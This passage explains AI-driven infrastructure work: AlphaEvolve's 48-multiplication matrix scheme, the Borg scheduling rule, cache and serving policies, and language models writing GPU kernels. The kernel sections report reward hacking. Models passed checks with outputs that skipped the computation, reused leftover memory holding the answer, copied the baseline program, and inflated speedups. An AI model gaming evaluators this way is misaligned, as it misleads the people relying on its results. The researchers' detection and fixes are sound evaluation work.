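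The new scheme also gives correct answers for matrices of real numbers, but its intermediate steps use complex numbers. Multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications, so the scheme's 48 complex multiplications can require as many as 144 real ones. In this form, the scheme was not useful for neural networks.

### Versions without complex numbers

A month later, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, removed the complex numbers. Their method relies on a symmetry of matrix multiplication. If U, V and W are invertible matrices, replacing A with U⁻¹AV and B with V⁻¹BW changes the product from AB to U⁻¹(AB)W, because V and V⁻¹ cancel. Multiplying by U on the left and W⁻¹ on the right then recovers AB.

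Applying these changes to a scheme's lists produces a new scheme with the same number of multiplications but different coefficients. The mathematicians found a choice of U, V and W that turned every coefficient in AlphaEvolve's scheme into an ordinary fraction. The result works in any number system that allows division by two. This excludes binary arithmetic, where AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication scheme still uses fewer multiplications. They also removed the complex numbers from the 63-multiplication scheme for multiplying 3 × 4 by 4 × 7 matrices.

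Dumas and colleagues point out that AlphaEvolve may not have been the first to find a scheme with 48 multiplications, because Igor Kaporin had announced a similar scheme using complex numbers in November 2024. His scheme differs from AlphaEvolve's, though, and later work found that no change of this kind could remove the complex numbers from it.

Even older methods multiply 4 × 4 matrices of ordinary numbers with fewer than 49 multiplications. Shmuel Winograd published one in 1968, based on this identity:

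x1×y1 + x2×y2 = (x1 + y2) × (x2 + y1) − x1×x2 − y1×y2

The left side is part of one entry of the product, with the x's from a row of A and the y's from a column of B. The term x1×x2 depends only on the row, so the program can compute it once per row and reuse it for every column. Likewise, it can compute y1×y2 once per column and reuse it for every row. A 4 × 4 product therefore needs 48 multiplications in total, with 32 for the main terms, 8 for the rows and 8 for the columns.

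However, the identity assumes that x2×y2 equals y2×x2. This holds for numbers but generally not for matrices, so the method cannot be applied to blocks. Novikov and colleagues exclude such methods from their comparison for this reason. AlphaEvolve reached 48 multiplications with a scheme that works on blocks, so it can speed up the multiplication of large matrices.

### What one fewer multiplication is worth

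Going from 49 to 48 multiplications lowers the exponent from log4(49), about 2.807, to log4(48), about 2.793. Each round of the scheme needs 2% fewer multiplications than two rounds of Strassen's, and the savings compound over repeated rounds. Multiplying 16,384 × 16,384 matrices takes seven rounds to get down to single numbers, so the total number of multiplications falls by 13%.

The additions can outweigh this. Two rounds of Strassen's scheme take 198 block additions. The first version of the 48-multiplication scheme without complex numbers takes 315 operations on blocks, mostly additions and a few multiplications by constants such as 2 or ¼. If the program continues down to single numbers, the total number of operations of all kinds is roughly

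- 7 × N^2.807 for Strassen's scheme
- 10.84 × N^2.793 for the 48-multiplication scheme

The second total becomes smaller only when N reaches about 6 trillion. Dumas and colleagues expect that a better version could use only 230 block operations, which would lower the crossover to matrices about 38,000 across. They can reduce the additions further by first converting the matrices to another set of coordinates, but similar conversions also help Strassen's scheme.

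### Did these algorithms make training cheaper?

AI training consists mostly of matrix multiplication, but the number of multiplications does not seem to be the main obstacle to making it faster. Standard libraries still multiply matrices in the ordinary way, even though Strassen's 1969 scheme can replace 64 block products with 49. If matrix multiplication took 90% of a training run and additions took no time, that change would shorten the run by 21%. Going from 49 products to 48 would save another 1.4 percentage points.

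One obstacle is memory traffic. An ordinary multiplication kernel keeps running totals on the chip, so its additions need no extra reads from or writes to main memory. Strassen-like schemes add whole blocks together before and after multiplying them, and these additions are heavily memory-bound.

At the H100's full arithmetic speed, multiplying two 2,048 × 2,048 blocks takes about 17 microseconds. Adding two such blocks takes about 7.5 microseconds if the chip has to read both from main memory and write back the result, at two bytes per number. Avoiding one multiplication therefore saves enough time for about two additions. The 48-multiplication scheme needs 16 fewer block multiplications than the ordinary method, which saves enough time for 37 additions, but it needs 315 operations on blocks.

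Larger blocks help, because the work of multiplying blocks grows faster with their size than the work of adding them. Fusion also removes some of the memory traffic, and it helped AlphaTensor's schemes on the V100 and the TPU v2. But the H100 can perform more than twice as many operations as the V100 in the time each takes to move one byte, so saving multiplications by doing more block additions is less worthwhile on newer chips.

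The chips are also designed for the ordinary method. The V100 has circuits called tensor cores, each of which multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices by performing all 64 multiplications at once and adding up the results. A program that used 48 multiplications on single numbers would have to run on other, much slower circuits. The new schemes can help only when they are applied to large blocks, with the tensor cores doing the multiplication within each block.

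Rounding is another difficulty. Strassen's formula for the top-right entry is c2 = a1 × (b2 − b4) + (a1 + a2) × b4. If a1 = 1, a2 = 0, b2 = 0.3 and b4 = 10,000, the right answer is 0.3, but a computer that keeps four significant digits rounds b2 − b4 from −9,999.7 to −10,000 and gets 0. The ordinary method computes 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 10,000 and gets 0.3. Training commonly uses 16-bit numbers with only two or three significant digits, so such errors are a serious concern.

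In *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) searched for the version of the 48-multiplication scheme that magnifies rounding errors least. By one measure, the proven limit on its error grows with matrix size N as N^2.34, compared with N^2.63 for their first version and N^2.77 for Strassen's scheme. By a stricter measure based on the largest entry in each matrix, Strassen's scheme still has a slight advantage.

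In tests on random matrices, the new version was almost always the most accurate of the fast schemes. The published error limits compare fast schemes only with one another, so they do not show whether any is accurate enough to replace ordinary multiplication in training.

The published evidence for these schemes consists of mathematical results and benchmarks, none of which shows a cheaper training run. AlphaTensor's timings are for single multiplications of very large matrices on two chips that are now several generations old. In the July 2026 revision of their first paper, Dumas and colleagues still called the removal of complex numbers a first step towards showing that AlphaEvolve's schemes are practical. They also listed remaining tasks, including finding an order of operations that needs little temporary memory and uses the chip's cache well.

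The paper that announced the 48-multiplication scheme also reported that AlphaEvolve had sped up the training of Gemini, so the two results are easy to confuse. The speedup came from a better rule for choosing tile sizes, which doesn't change the number of multiplications.

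## 2024: a scheduling rule for Google's data centres

AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrote one short function and an evaluator scored each version. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch's use, mainly on problems in pure mathematics but also on bin packing, which resembles fitting jobs onto computers. By May 2024, Google was using a rule that an early version of AlphaEvolve had found to help assign jobs to machines across its data centres.

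### FunSearch and bin packing

In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program must put each one into a bin straight away. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. Two common, simple rules are first fit, which uses the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which uses the bin with the least room that can still hold the item.

The researchers wrote a fixed program that scores every bin and puts the item into the one with the highest score. FunSearch could change only the scoring function, which started out as best fit. The search repeated four steps:

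1. The system picked two earlier versions of the function from its database, favouring high scores and short code. It put them in a prompt, the lower-scoring one first, followed by the opening line of a new function.
2. Codey, a Google language model trained on code, wrote the rest of the new function.
3. The evaluator ran the function on sample packing problems. It discarded the function if it ran too long or produced an invalid packing.
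4. The database stored the functions that worked, along with their scores.

The database kept programs in separate populations, called islands. Every four hours, the system emptied the half of the islands whose best programs scored lowest and restarted each with the best program from a surviving island. This kept the search from getting stuck on one idea. The language model wrote about a million functions in all.

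The researchers compared the rules by how many more bins they used than a theoretical minimum, which assumes that the program knows every item in advance:

| Test problems | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1, the benchmark set with the fewest items | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR4, the benchmark set with the most items | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| 5,000 items, sizes typical of job scheduling | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
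| 100,000 items, sizes typical of job scheduling | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

FunSearch developed its function for the benchmark sets on problems the size of OR1, but the function beat best fit by the widest margin on the larger problems.

Many of the functions FunSearch found generally put an item in a nearly full bin only if it fills the bin almost exactly. Otherwise they choose a bin that will still have useful space afterwards. Best fit, by contrast, would put an item of size 3 in a bin with 4 units free rather than one with 7, leaving a gap of 1 that may never be filled.

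First fit and best fit are general-purpose rules, whereas FunSearch tuned its functions to a particular mix of item sizes, which probably explains some of their advantage. A company whose mix of jobs is similar from day to day can benefit from tuning a scheduling rule to that mix.

### AlphaEvolve's loop

FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines. AlphaEvolve can edit hundreds of lines in any programming language. It needs thousands of attempts instead of millions, so it can afford tests that take hours. Novikov and colleagues describe the process, which goes as follows:

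1. An engineer marks the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change and writes a function that scores the result. The starting code can be crude, but it has to run.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its database to improve. It builds a prompt from that program, several earlier ones and their scores. The engineer can add background such as equations or research papers, and a language model can suggest further instructions.
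3. Language models propose edits. Each edit quotes a passage of the existing code and gives its replacement. The version described in the 2025 paper used two models: Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many ideas quickly, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro produced fewer but better ones.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and tests the new program in stages of increasing difficulty. A program that does badly at one stage does not go on to the next, which saves the expensive tests for promising candidates. A single candidate can take around 100 hours of computing, spread over many machines.
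5. The database stores the program and its scores, and the loop returns to step 2.

The database combines islands with a method called MAP-elites, which keeps the best program of each type instead of only the best overall. An engineer can also score programs on several measures at once. Novikov and colleagues found that this often improves results even when only one measure matters, perhaps because programs that do well on different measures give the language model more varied examples.

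The researchers tested which parts of AlphaEvolve mattered by removing them one at a time on two mathematical tasks: finding matrix multiplication schemes, and finding how many equal spheres can touch a central one. On both tasks, results got worse when the model always started from the original program instead of building on earlier improvements, and when the prompt contained no background about the problem. On the matrix task, results also got worse when AlphaEvolve used only a small language model, could edit only one function, or could not improve its own instructions. The researchers did not repeat these tests on scheduling. The ability to edit a whole file may have mattered less there, because the scheduling rule is only a few lines long.

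### How Borg assigns jobs

A system called Borg decides which machine runs each job in Google's data centres. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes groups of typically 10,000 machines, and some groups receive more than 10,000 tasks a minute. Services such as Gmail and web search share these machines with batch jobs that take from seconds to days.

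Borg first finds machines that have enough free resources and meet the job's other requirements. It then scores them and picks the best. The score depends partly on whether a machine already has the necessary software and whether Borg would have to stop less important work to make room.

How well the job fits also matters. A job needs both processors (CPUs) and memory, so a machine that runs out of one cannot use what it has left of the other. Engineers call this leftover capacity stranded. If a job that needs 4 CPUs and 16 GB of memory goes to a machine with 5 CPUs and 64 GB free, it leaves 1 CPU and 48 GB. Most of that memory will go unused unless later jobs need a lot of memory and very little processing.

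Borg's engineers had worked on this problem for years. Their original method tended to spread jobs across all the machines, which left too few large spaces for large jobs. Best fit left some machines almost empty, but it packed the others so tightly that jobs ran poorly when they had bursts of activity or needed more resources than estimated. By 2015, Borg used a hybrid designed to reduce stranding, which packed jobs 3 to 5% more efficiently than best fit. Verma and colleagues noted that raising utilisation by a few percentage points could save millions of dollars.

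### The evolved rule

AlphaEvolve started from the scoring function that Borg was using at the time. Let c be the CPUs a job needs divided by the CPUs free on a machine, and let m be the same fraction for memory. The function it found is

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The sum c + m measures how much of the machine's free capacity the job would use, and it is at most 2 because the job has to fit. The other two terms measure the mismatch between the job and the machine. They add up to 2 when the job would take equal shares of the free CPUs and free memory, and grow without limit as the shares move apart.

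For the job that needs 4 CPUs and 16 GB, four possible machines score as follows:

| Free on the machine | c | m | c + m | m/c + c/m | Score | Left after placing the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 CPUs, 64 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | −2.5 | 12 CPUs, 48 GB |
| 8 CPUs, 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | −3.0 | 4 CPUs, 16 GB |
| 4 CPUs, 16 GB | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −4.0 | Nothing |
| 5 CPUs, 64 GB | 0.8 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 3.51 | −4.56 | 1 CPU, 48 GB |

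The rule gives the highest scores to machines whose free CPUs and memory are in the same proportion as the job's needs. Among equally well-matched machines, it prefers those with more room, so a machine with twice the room the job needs scores higher than an exact fit, which the best-fit method would choose. This preference for room resembles Borg's original method of spreading jobs out, but the rule adds a penalty for mismatch.

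If one share is four times the other, the mismatch terms add up to 4.25, so the machine scores below every perfectly matched one, including the exact fit, no matter how much room it has. For a small job on a mostly empty machine, c and m are both close to zero, so the score depends almost entirely on the mismatch.

The rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found suitable. A bad rule could therefore waste capacity, but it could not send a job to a machine without room for it.

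### What the 0.7% measures

During the search, a simulator of Google's data centres scored each candidate rule on past snapshots of jobs and machine capacity. The researchers then tested the best-scoring rule on more recent data that the search had not used. It beat the rule then in use, so Google introduced it across all its data centres. Measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator and showed that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded.

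In May 2025, Novikov and colleagues reported that Google had been using the rule for more than a year. This is stronger evidence than a benchmark result because it comes from live machines and compares the rule with one that engineers had already tuned.

Google had also considered deep reinforcement learning, which would have produced a neural network instead of a formula. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve's code performed better, though they give no figures for the comparison. They also valued being able to read the code. Unlike a neural network, the rule is simple to check. An engineer can work out the scores by hand, as in the table above, to see why Borg chose a particular machine, and can predict what the rule will do with an unusual job. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had made a similar case for FunSearch's programs, adding that neural networks typically need specialised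 hardware.

The 0.7% saving covers all of Google's work, not AI training specifically. The rule's formula includes only CPUs and memory, not the TPUs and GPUs that do most of the arithmetic in training. AI benefits indirectly, because AI projects also use ordinary machines, for example to prepare data, and because capacity recovered anywhere reduces the number of machines Google has to buy. Google has not published an estimate of this benefit.

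It is also unclear how much the language model contributed. The final rule is a short formula with two inputs, and a conventional search over simple formulas, using the same simulator, might have found an equally good one. Google has not reported a comparison of the two methods.

### Rules for caches

Google later applied AlphaEvolve to other parts of its infrastructure. In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues reported that it had found better rules for deciding what to remove from a cache, a small, fast store for data that programs are likely to need again. The search took two days, whereas similar work had previously taken people months. In Spanner, Google's distributed database, a new rule for reorganising stored data reduced extra data writes by 20%. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026, according to Anant Nawalgaria, a product manager at the company.

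Outside Google, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, tested how well rules of this kind carry over from one workload to another. Their system, PolicySmith, writes a function that ranks the items in a cache, and the cache removes the lowest-ranked item when it needs space. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 25 versions of this function in each of 20 rounds, and the prompt for each round included the best two so far. The evaluator used a single recording of one machine's storage requests to measure how often a requested item would have been missing from the cache.

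The researchers ran eight searches, each on a different recording. Each resulting rule matched or beat 14 established rules on the recording used to develop it. The results were less consistent on other recordings. In a collection of 105, four of the rules each beat every established rule on between 14% and 48% of the recordings. The best of the four came second on average, behind an older rule called GDSF. This suggests such a search is most useful when the evaluator closely matches the work the rule will handle, as Google's simulator did for Borg.

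### Rules for serving language models

The workload of a language-model service can change within minutes, as requests arrive in bursts and chips join or leave the system. The provider can respond by rearranging which chips run which parts of the model, but working out a new arrangement and switching to it both take time. In tests reported in *AUTOPOIESIS* (Jiang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a policy tuned for steady traffic lost 40% of its throughput during bursts, and one tuned for bursts lost 35% in steady traffic.

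Their system therefore keeps rewriting its policy while the service runs. One part handles requests under the current policy and records recent traffic and the available chips. In the background, a language model writes new policies, and an evaluator tests them against those records. When a new policy does better, it replaces the old one. Jiang and colleagues report that the system performed 34% better on average, and up to 53% better, than existing serving systems.

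A survey by Shen, Huang and Dong (2026), in *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, collects other results, including one from Glia, a system of several language-model agents that designed a rule for sending requests to servers. In a simulator, requests finished 2.2 times as fast on average under this rule as when each went to the least busy server. The rule matched a design that had taken a human expert two weeks. Requests finished 1.6 times as fast as they did under a rule found in the same simulator by OpenEvolve, an open-source program modelled on AlphaEvolve.

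*Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) describes several uses of OpenEvolve on systems problems. One concerned mixture-of-experts models, in which some of the parallel sub-networks, or experts, receive far more tokens than others, so a serving system must periodically recalculate how to spread the experts over its chips. OpenEvolve found an algorithm that cut the time for this calculation from 19.6 milliseconds to 3.7, though it does not speed up the model itself. In a case study on repairing faulty monitoring data, the main benefit was that the AI's attempts gave the researchers ideas for a better algorithm of their own. None of the case studies cost more than $20 in language-model fees. A follow-up paper, *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), reports that the approach can already beat human-designed baselines on important performance problems, but describes it as very early.

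### Scheduling and configuring training jobs

SchedMate, another system in the survey by Shen and colleagues, is more directly relevant to training than the Borg rule. It helps schedule jobs on shared GPU clusters by using language models to estimate each job's running time from its source code, its logs and past jobs. On a real cluster, it cut the average time from submitting a job to finishing it by a factor of 1.24. That time includes waiting in the queue, so the jobs did not necessarily need less computation.

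OptiCo uses language-model agents to decide how to divide a training job among GPUs. On average, its settings used the chips 1.84% more efficiently than the best settings experts found, and each configuration cost $0.26 in model fees. OptiCo's developers estimate that a 2% gain would save about 1,280 GPU-hours when training a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens.

The quality of the evaluator can matter more than the language model. Primus, an agent that also chooses training settings, normally predicts how fast a setting will run from measurements on a single machine. When the researchers replaced this with a cruder formula, the agent found settings with a predicted gain of only 2.3%, while a conventional program that tried all 530 options with the same formula reached 8.6%. Primus's main result was a measured 27% improvement over a published configuration, but part of that came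 from switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.

Shen and colleagues found that most of the largest gains came from simulators and test programs, while most results on real clusters were speedups of between 1.02x and 1.79x. SchedMate's simulator came within 3.7% of measurements on the real cluster. They caution that the studies also differ in workload, scale and baseline. Of the scheduling and serving systems they compared, only AlphaEvolve was reported to have been used in production. Search costs leave out the work of building the evaluators. Several studies reported reward hacking, or searches that stopped improving until the researchers changed which parts of the code the language model could edit.

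## December 2024 to May 2025: language models begin to write GPU kernels

A GPU kernel can run to hundreds of lines, whereas the scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found for Borg fits on one. The kernel's code controls what every thread does and when data moves, and one wrong index can ruin the output. Language models had also been trained on little code of this kind. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that CUDA, the language most programmers use to write kernels for NVIDIA's GPUs, made up only 0.073% of The Stack, a popular collection of open-source code. The paper's benchmark, which Stanford released in December 2024, gave researchers a common way to measure how well models could write kernels.

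### How KernelBench works

Each KernelBench task is a short PyTorch program. The model has to write a replacement that produces the same output in less time, and it can choose which operations to rewrite and in what language. The 250 tasks come in three levels:

- Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication or a convolution. PyTorch already calls expert-tuned kernels for many of them.
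- Level 2 has 100 short sequences, such as a convolution followed by a few small operations. A model can gain time here by fusing them.
- Level 3 has 50 complete networks, including AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and MiniGPT, a small language model.

The evaluator runs both programs on five sets of random numbers, always of the same size, and compares the outputs. It allows small differences, with absolute and relative tolerances of 0.01. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's announcement, *KernelBench*, explains that the lab chose these generous tolerances so that models could use lower-precision numbers or a different algorithm. The lab fixed the sizes because it wanted a way to produce specialised kernels with little effort. If the outputs match, the evaluator runs each program 100 times and compares the average times.

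Five inputs were enough to catch ordinary mistakes. In a trial with 100 generated kernels, the 50 that passed on five inputs also passed on 100 inputs, and the 19 that computed wrong values failed on every input. The trial did not address code that exploits the evaluator, which became a problem once researchers began searching intensively for faster kernels.

A model that writes a few very fast kernels and many broken ones is hard to compare with one that writes many correct but slow ones. Ouyang and colleagues therefore score models with a measure called fast_p:

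fast_p = (number of tasks with a correct kernel and a speedup above p) / (total number of tasks)

Suppose a model attempts five tasks. Three of its kernels are correct and run at 3, 1.2 and 0.6 times the speed of PyTorch. The fourth runs five times as fast as PyTorch but gives wrong answers, so it doesn't count, and the fifth does not compile. Then fast_0, the share of correct kernels, is 3/5, or 60%. Two of the correct kernels beat PyTorch, so fast_1 is 40%. Only one is more than twice as fast, so fast_2 is 20%.

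### The first scores

The table shows fast_1 for single attempts on an L40S, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU. The models are those of late 2024 and January 2025.

| Model | Level 1, direct PyTorch | Level 2, direct | Level 3, direct | Level 1, compiled PyTorch | Level 2, compiled | Level 3, compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 5% | 0% | 18% | 4% | 4% |
| OpenAI o1 | 10% | 24% | 12% | 28% | 19% | 4% |
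| DeepSeek-V3 | 6% | 4% | 8% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12% | 36% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10% | 7% | 2% | 29% | 2% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3% | 0% | 2% | 16% | 0% | 0% |

The two reasoning models, o1 and R1, did best, but they still failed to produce a correct kernel on up to 55% of tasks. The other models failed on more than 70%. The reasoning models did better mainly because less of their code crashed or failed to compile. Among kernels that ran, all the models had similar trouble getting the right answer.

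Most models beat compiled PyTorch more often than uncompiled PyTorch on Level 1, although compiling usually makes programs faster. Compiled code has a small fixed overhead each time it runs, and many of the tasks were so short that this overhead mattered. Dozens finished within microseconds on an H100. Stanford Scaling Intelligence later corrected this flaw in *KernelBench v0.1*.

The largest speedup that Ouyang and colleagues describe, 13x, also depended heavily on the baseline. The task was to multiply a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except on its diagonal, by an ordinary one. The PyTorch program built the full matrix, zeros included, and performed a complete matrix multiplication. The generated kernel multiplied each row of the second matrix by a single number, which gives the same result. This improvement is useful to a researcher who has written such a program, but it did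 not require a better kernel than NVIDIA's for ordinary matrix multiplication.

The models were far behind PyTorch on ordinary matrix multiplication. The researchers found no kernel that successfully used the GPU's tensor cores. When they described the GPU in the prompt, R1 tried to use them in about half of the Level 1 matrix multiplication tasks, but most attempts did not compile. Showing o1 an example of tiling made its matrix kernels faster, though still slower than PyTorch's.

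### More attempts and better feedback

When an evaluator checks code automatically, a model can attempt the same task many times. The simplest method is to generate many independent kernels and keep the fastest correct one. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 87%. With 100 attempts per task, DeepSeek-V3's fast_1 on Level 2 rose from 4% to 37%. But repetition does not help when the model has almost no chance of success. DeepSeek-V3 never produced a correct kernel for 34 of the convolution tasks.

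The alternative is to show the model its previous kernel and what happened when it ran. Ouyang and colleagues tested this over ten rounds, adding one kind of feedback at a time. These are DeepSeek-R1's results, as the share of tasks on which at least one kernel was correct and faster than direct PyTorch:

| What the model saw | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task, one attempt | 12% | 36% | 2% |
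| Its previous code | 18% | 44% | 4% |
| Also compiler errors and test results | 41% | 62% | 12% |
| Also a breakdown of running time by operation | 43% | 72% | 18% |

Most of the gain on Levels 1 and 2 came from the error messages. A compiler error identifies the faulty line, but a failed correctness check shows only that the numbers are wrong. On most of the tasks R1 never solved at these levels, its kernels failed the correctness check. Weaker models benefited less from the feedback, and Llama 3.1 70B never exceeded 9% on any level.

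In February 2025, NVIDIA's *Automating GPU Kernel Generation with DeepSeek-R1 and Inference Time Scaling* described a longer version of this loop. NVIDIA's engineers wanted kernels for variants of attention, such as one that adjusts each score according to the distance between two tokens. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a kernel, a verifier program tested it on an H100 and wrote a new prompt based on the result, and the loop continued for a fixed time, typically 15 minutes. NVIDIA reported that some of the resulting kernels were better than those written by skilled engineers.

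On KernelBench, the workflow produced correct kernels for all Level 1 tasks and 96% of Level 2 tasks. These figures measure correctness (fast_0), and a correct kernel can be much slower than PyTorch. R1 had already produced a working kernel on more than 90% of the same tasks within ten rounds of ordinary feedback, so the advance is smaller than it may seem.

### METR's search and the faulty tasks

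METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, suspected that the first KernelBench scores understated what models could do. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, also from February 2025, describes an agent that its researchers built in about four weeks of engineering work.

Before running the benchmark, METR inspected the tasks and removed 45 of the 250. Some of these had outputs between −0.01 and 0.01. Because the evaluator accepts errors of up to 0.01, a kernel that returned only zeros could pass. Others had an answer that did not depend on the input, such as the average of a softmax, the function that turns a list of scores into weights adding up to one. For 1,000 scores, the average weight is always 0.001, so a program could return that number without calculating anything. METR also removed tasks whose outputs barely changed from one random input to the next, since a kernel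 could store an old answer and reuse it. It repaired some other tasks and added 14 based on newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3.

The agent combined repeated attempts with feedback:

1. It started eight attempts in parallel. The model could use PyTorch, CUDA or Triton, a simpler language for writing kernels, and had documentation for the last two.
2. When an attempt finished, the agent picked a starting point for a new one from the original program and the kernels written so far, taking their speedups into account.
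3. It continued for 300 attempts per task, or 40 with o1, which cost about eight times as much to run.

METR reported the geometric mean speedup on an H100, using the best result for each task. If every attempt was slower than the original program, METR counted the task as 1x, because a user could keep the old code. This can raise the mean substantially. For example, two tasks with speedups of 4x and 0.25x have a geometric mean of 1x, but the mean is 2x if the second task counts as 1x.

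By this measure, the best kernels from the models in the original study gave a speedup of 1.05x. METR's agent reached 1.81x with o3-mini, a small, newly released OpenAI reasoning model. Taking the best kernel from any model for each task gave 2.01x, and the largest speedup on a single task was 30x. Results were still improving after 200 to 300 attempts.

The agent spent up to $35 in a run, compared with about $1 in the original experiments. METR calculated that optimizing a program with o3-mini would pay for itself if the program would run for more than 27 hours on an H100. At a speedup of 1.81x, a 27-hour job takes about 15 hours, and the 12 hours saved are worth about $24 at the $2 an hour that Erdil assumes. Human engineers often charge thousands of dollars per kernel, so METR thought the agent would be most useful for small projects that could not afford an engineer.

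Large developers had less to gain, because the baseline was plain PyTorch and METR estimated that a leading company spends about five engineer-years optimizing inference for each new model design. The tasks used one GPU and covered only inference. None of the agent's kernels were as sophisticated as the expert-written FlashAttention-2, and the agent failed when METR asked it to adapt that kernel to new requirements.

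METR also removed 17 of the agent's solutions because they ran work in parallel streams, which its timer could not measure properly. It removed another that was implausibly fast, apparently because the new program had been given the memory where the original program had just stored its answer, so the correct output was already there. In the same month, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced speedups of up to 100-fold, which reward hacking had inflated.

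### Kevin-32B: training a model on speed

All these methods left the language model itself unchanged. In May 2025, Cognition AI, a company that makes AI coding tools, released Kevin-32B, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to write CUDA kernels. Cognition started from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters from the Chinese developer Qwen. The project had only a few interns and 32 H200 GPUs, according to ZenML's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for AI Coding Agents*.

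Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, describe the training. The model practised on 180 KernelBench tasks from Levels 1 and 2, and the evaluator scored each kernel as follows:

score = 0.3 + speedup if the kernel is correct, and 0 if it is not

A correct kernel at half of PyTorch's speed scores 0.8, and one at twice its speed scores 2.3. When the researchers raised the bonus for correctness to 1, the model concentrated on safe kernels and explored fewer ways to make them fast.

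In the first version of the training, the model had one attempt at each kernel, and its scores stopped improving after about 50 steps. An otherwise excellent kernel with one typing error scored zero, which discouraged ambitious attempts. The researchers then gave the model four turns per task, with the evaluator's feedback after each. To reward early work that led to something better, they added the scores from later turns to each turn's reward, multiplied by 0.4 for every turn of delay.

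Suppose the four kernels score 0, 0.8, 2.3 and 0. The rewards are then

- turn 1: 0 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 2.3 = 0.69
- turn 2: 0.8 + 0.4 × 2.3 = 1.72
- turn 3: 2.3
- turn 4: 0

The first kernel does not work, but it still receives a reward because the next two built on it. In each training step, the model made 16 such series of attempts at each of eight tasks, writing 512 kernels in all. The training method, GRPO, compares each reward with the average for the same task and makes the model more likely to write kernels like those with above-average rewards.

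The final test used 100 tasks that the model had not trained on, 80 of them newly written. For each task, each model made 16 series of eight attempts, and the table counts the best of the 128 kernels. A task with no correct kernel counts as a speedup of zero.

| Model | Tasks with a correct kernel | Average speedup | fast_1 | fast_1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin-32B | 82% | 1.10x | 43% | 20% |
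| Same model trained on single attempts | 82% | 0.85x | 43% | 16% |
| QwQ-32B, before training | 56% | 0.53x | 23% | 10% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 38% | 0.78x | 21% | 13% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 27% | 0.30x | 9% | 4% |

The average of 1.10x comes from large gains on a minority of tasks. On 57% of all tasks, Kevin produced nothing faster than direct PyTorch even with 128 tries. Making those tries in long series helped a great deal, since Kevin averaged only 0.65x with 128 separate single attempts.

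O3-mini's average of 0.30x is far below the 1.81x that METR reported for the same model three months earlier. The two groups used different tasks and GPUs, but much of the gap probably comes from their rules. METR counted a failure as 1x instead of zero, gave the model more than twice as many attempts, and let it use PyTorch and Triton, while Baronio and colleagues accepted only CUDA.

The researchers were strict because, in early experiments, a smaller model with 7 billion parameters often copied the PyTorch program it was supposed to replace. A copy is correct and runs at 1x the original speed, so it scores 1.3. If all the model's attempts without copying fail and score zero, training reinforces only copying. In some kernels, the copy was in a fallback that ran when the CUDA code failed. The researchers therefore gave a score of zero to any program that contained PyTorch's own operations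 or the commands for such a fallback. They also switched to the larger model, QwQ-32B, which could solve enough tasks without copying to learn from them. At first, even QwQ-32B avoided the hard part by rewriting only the small operations in a sequence and leaving the computationally intensive convolution to PyTorch.

Baronio and colleagues also found a bug in KernelBench like the one that had produced METR's implausible result. The evaluator ran the original program first, and the new kernel could then be assigned memory that still held the correct answer. A kernel that computed only part of the output could pass, because the rest was already in place. They fixed this by running the new kernel first.

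One of Kevin's successes came through repeated attempts at a three-dimensional convolution followed by three small operations. Its first kernel fused all four operations and ran at 1.06x. The second did not compile, and the third read memory in a worse order and fell to 0.61x. The fourth fixed the order and reached 1.19x. On the seventh turn, Kevin wrote the size of the convolution's window into the code as a constant. This let the compiler replace three loops with a plain list of instructions, and the speedup rose to 1.93x.

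### Stanford's kernels of May 2025

On 28 May 2025, three Stanford researchers, two of whom had worked on KernelBench, published a set of much faster kernels. They had been generating examples to train a better model, and the examples turned out to be good enough to report on their own. Ouyang, Mirhoseini and Liang (2025), in *Surprisingly Fast AI-Generated Kernels We Didn’t Mean to Publish (Yet)*, gave these results for an L40S, where 200% would mean half of PyTorch's running time:

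| Operation, with 32-bit inputs | Speed relative to direct PyTorch |
|---|---|
| Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices | 101.3% |
| Softmax | 111.8% |
| Convolution | 179.9% |
| Convolution and two smaller operations, fused | 290.1% |
| Layer normalisation | 484.4% |

Against compiled PyTorch, the fused kernel's figure was 189.0%.

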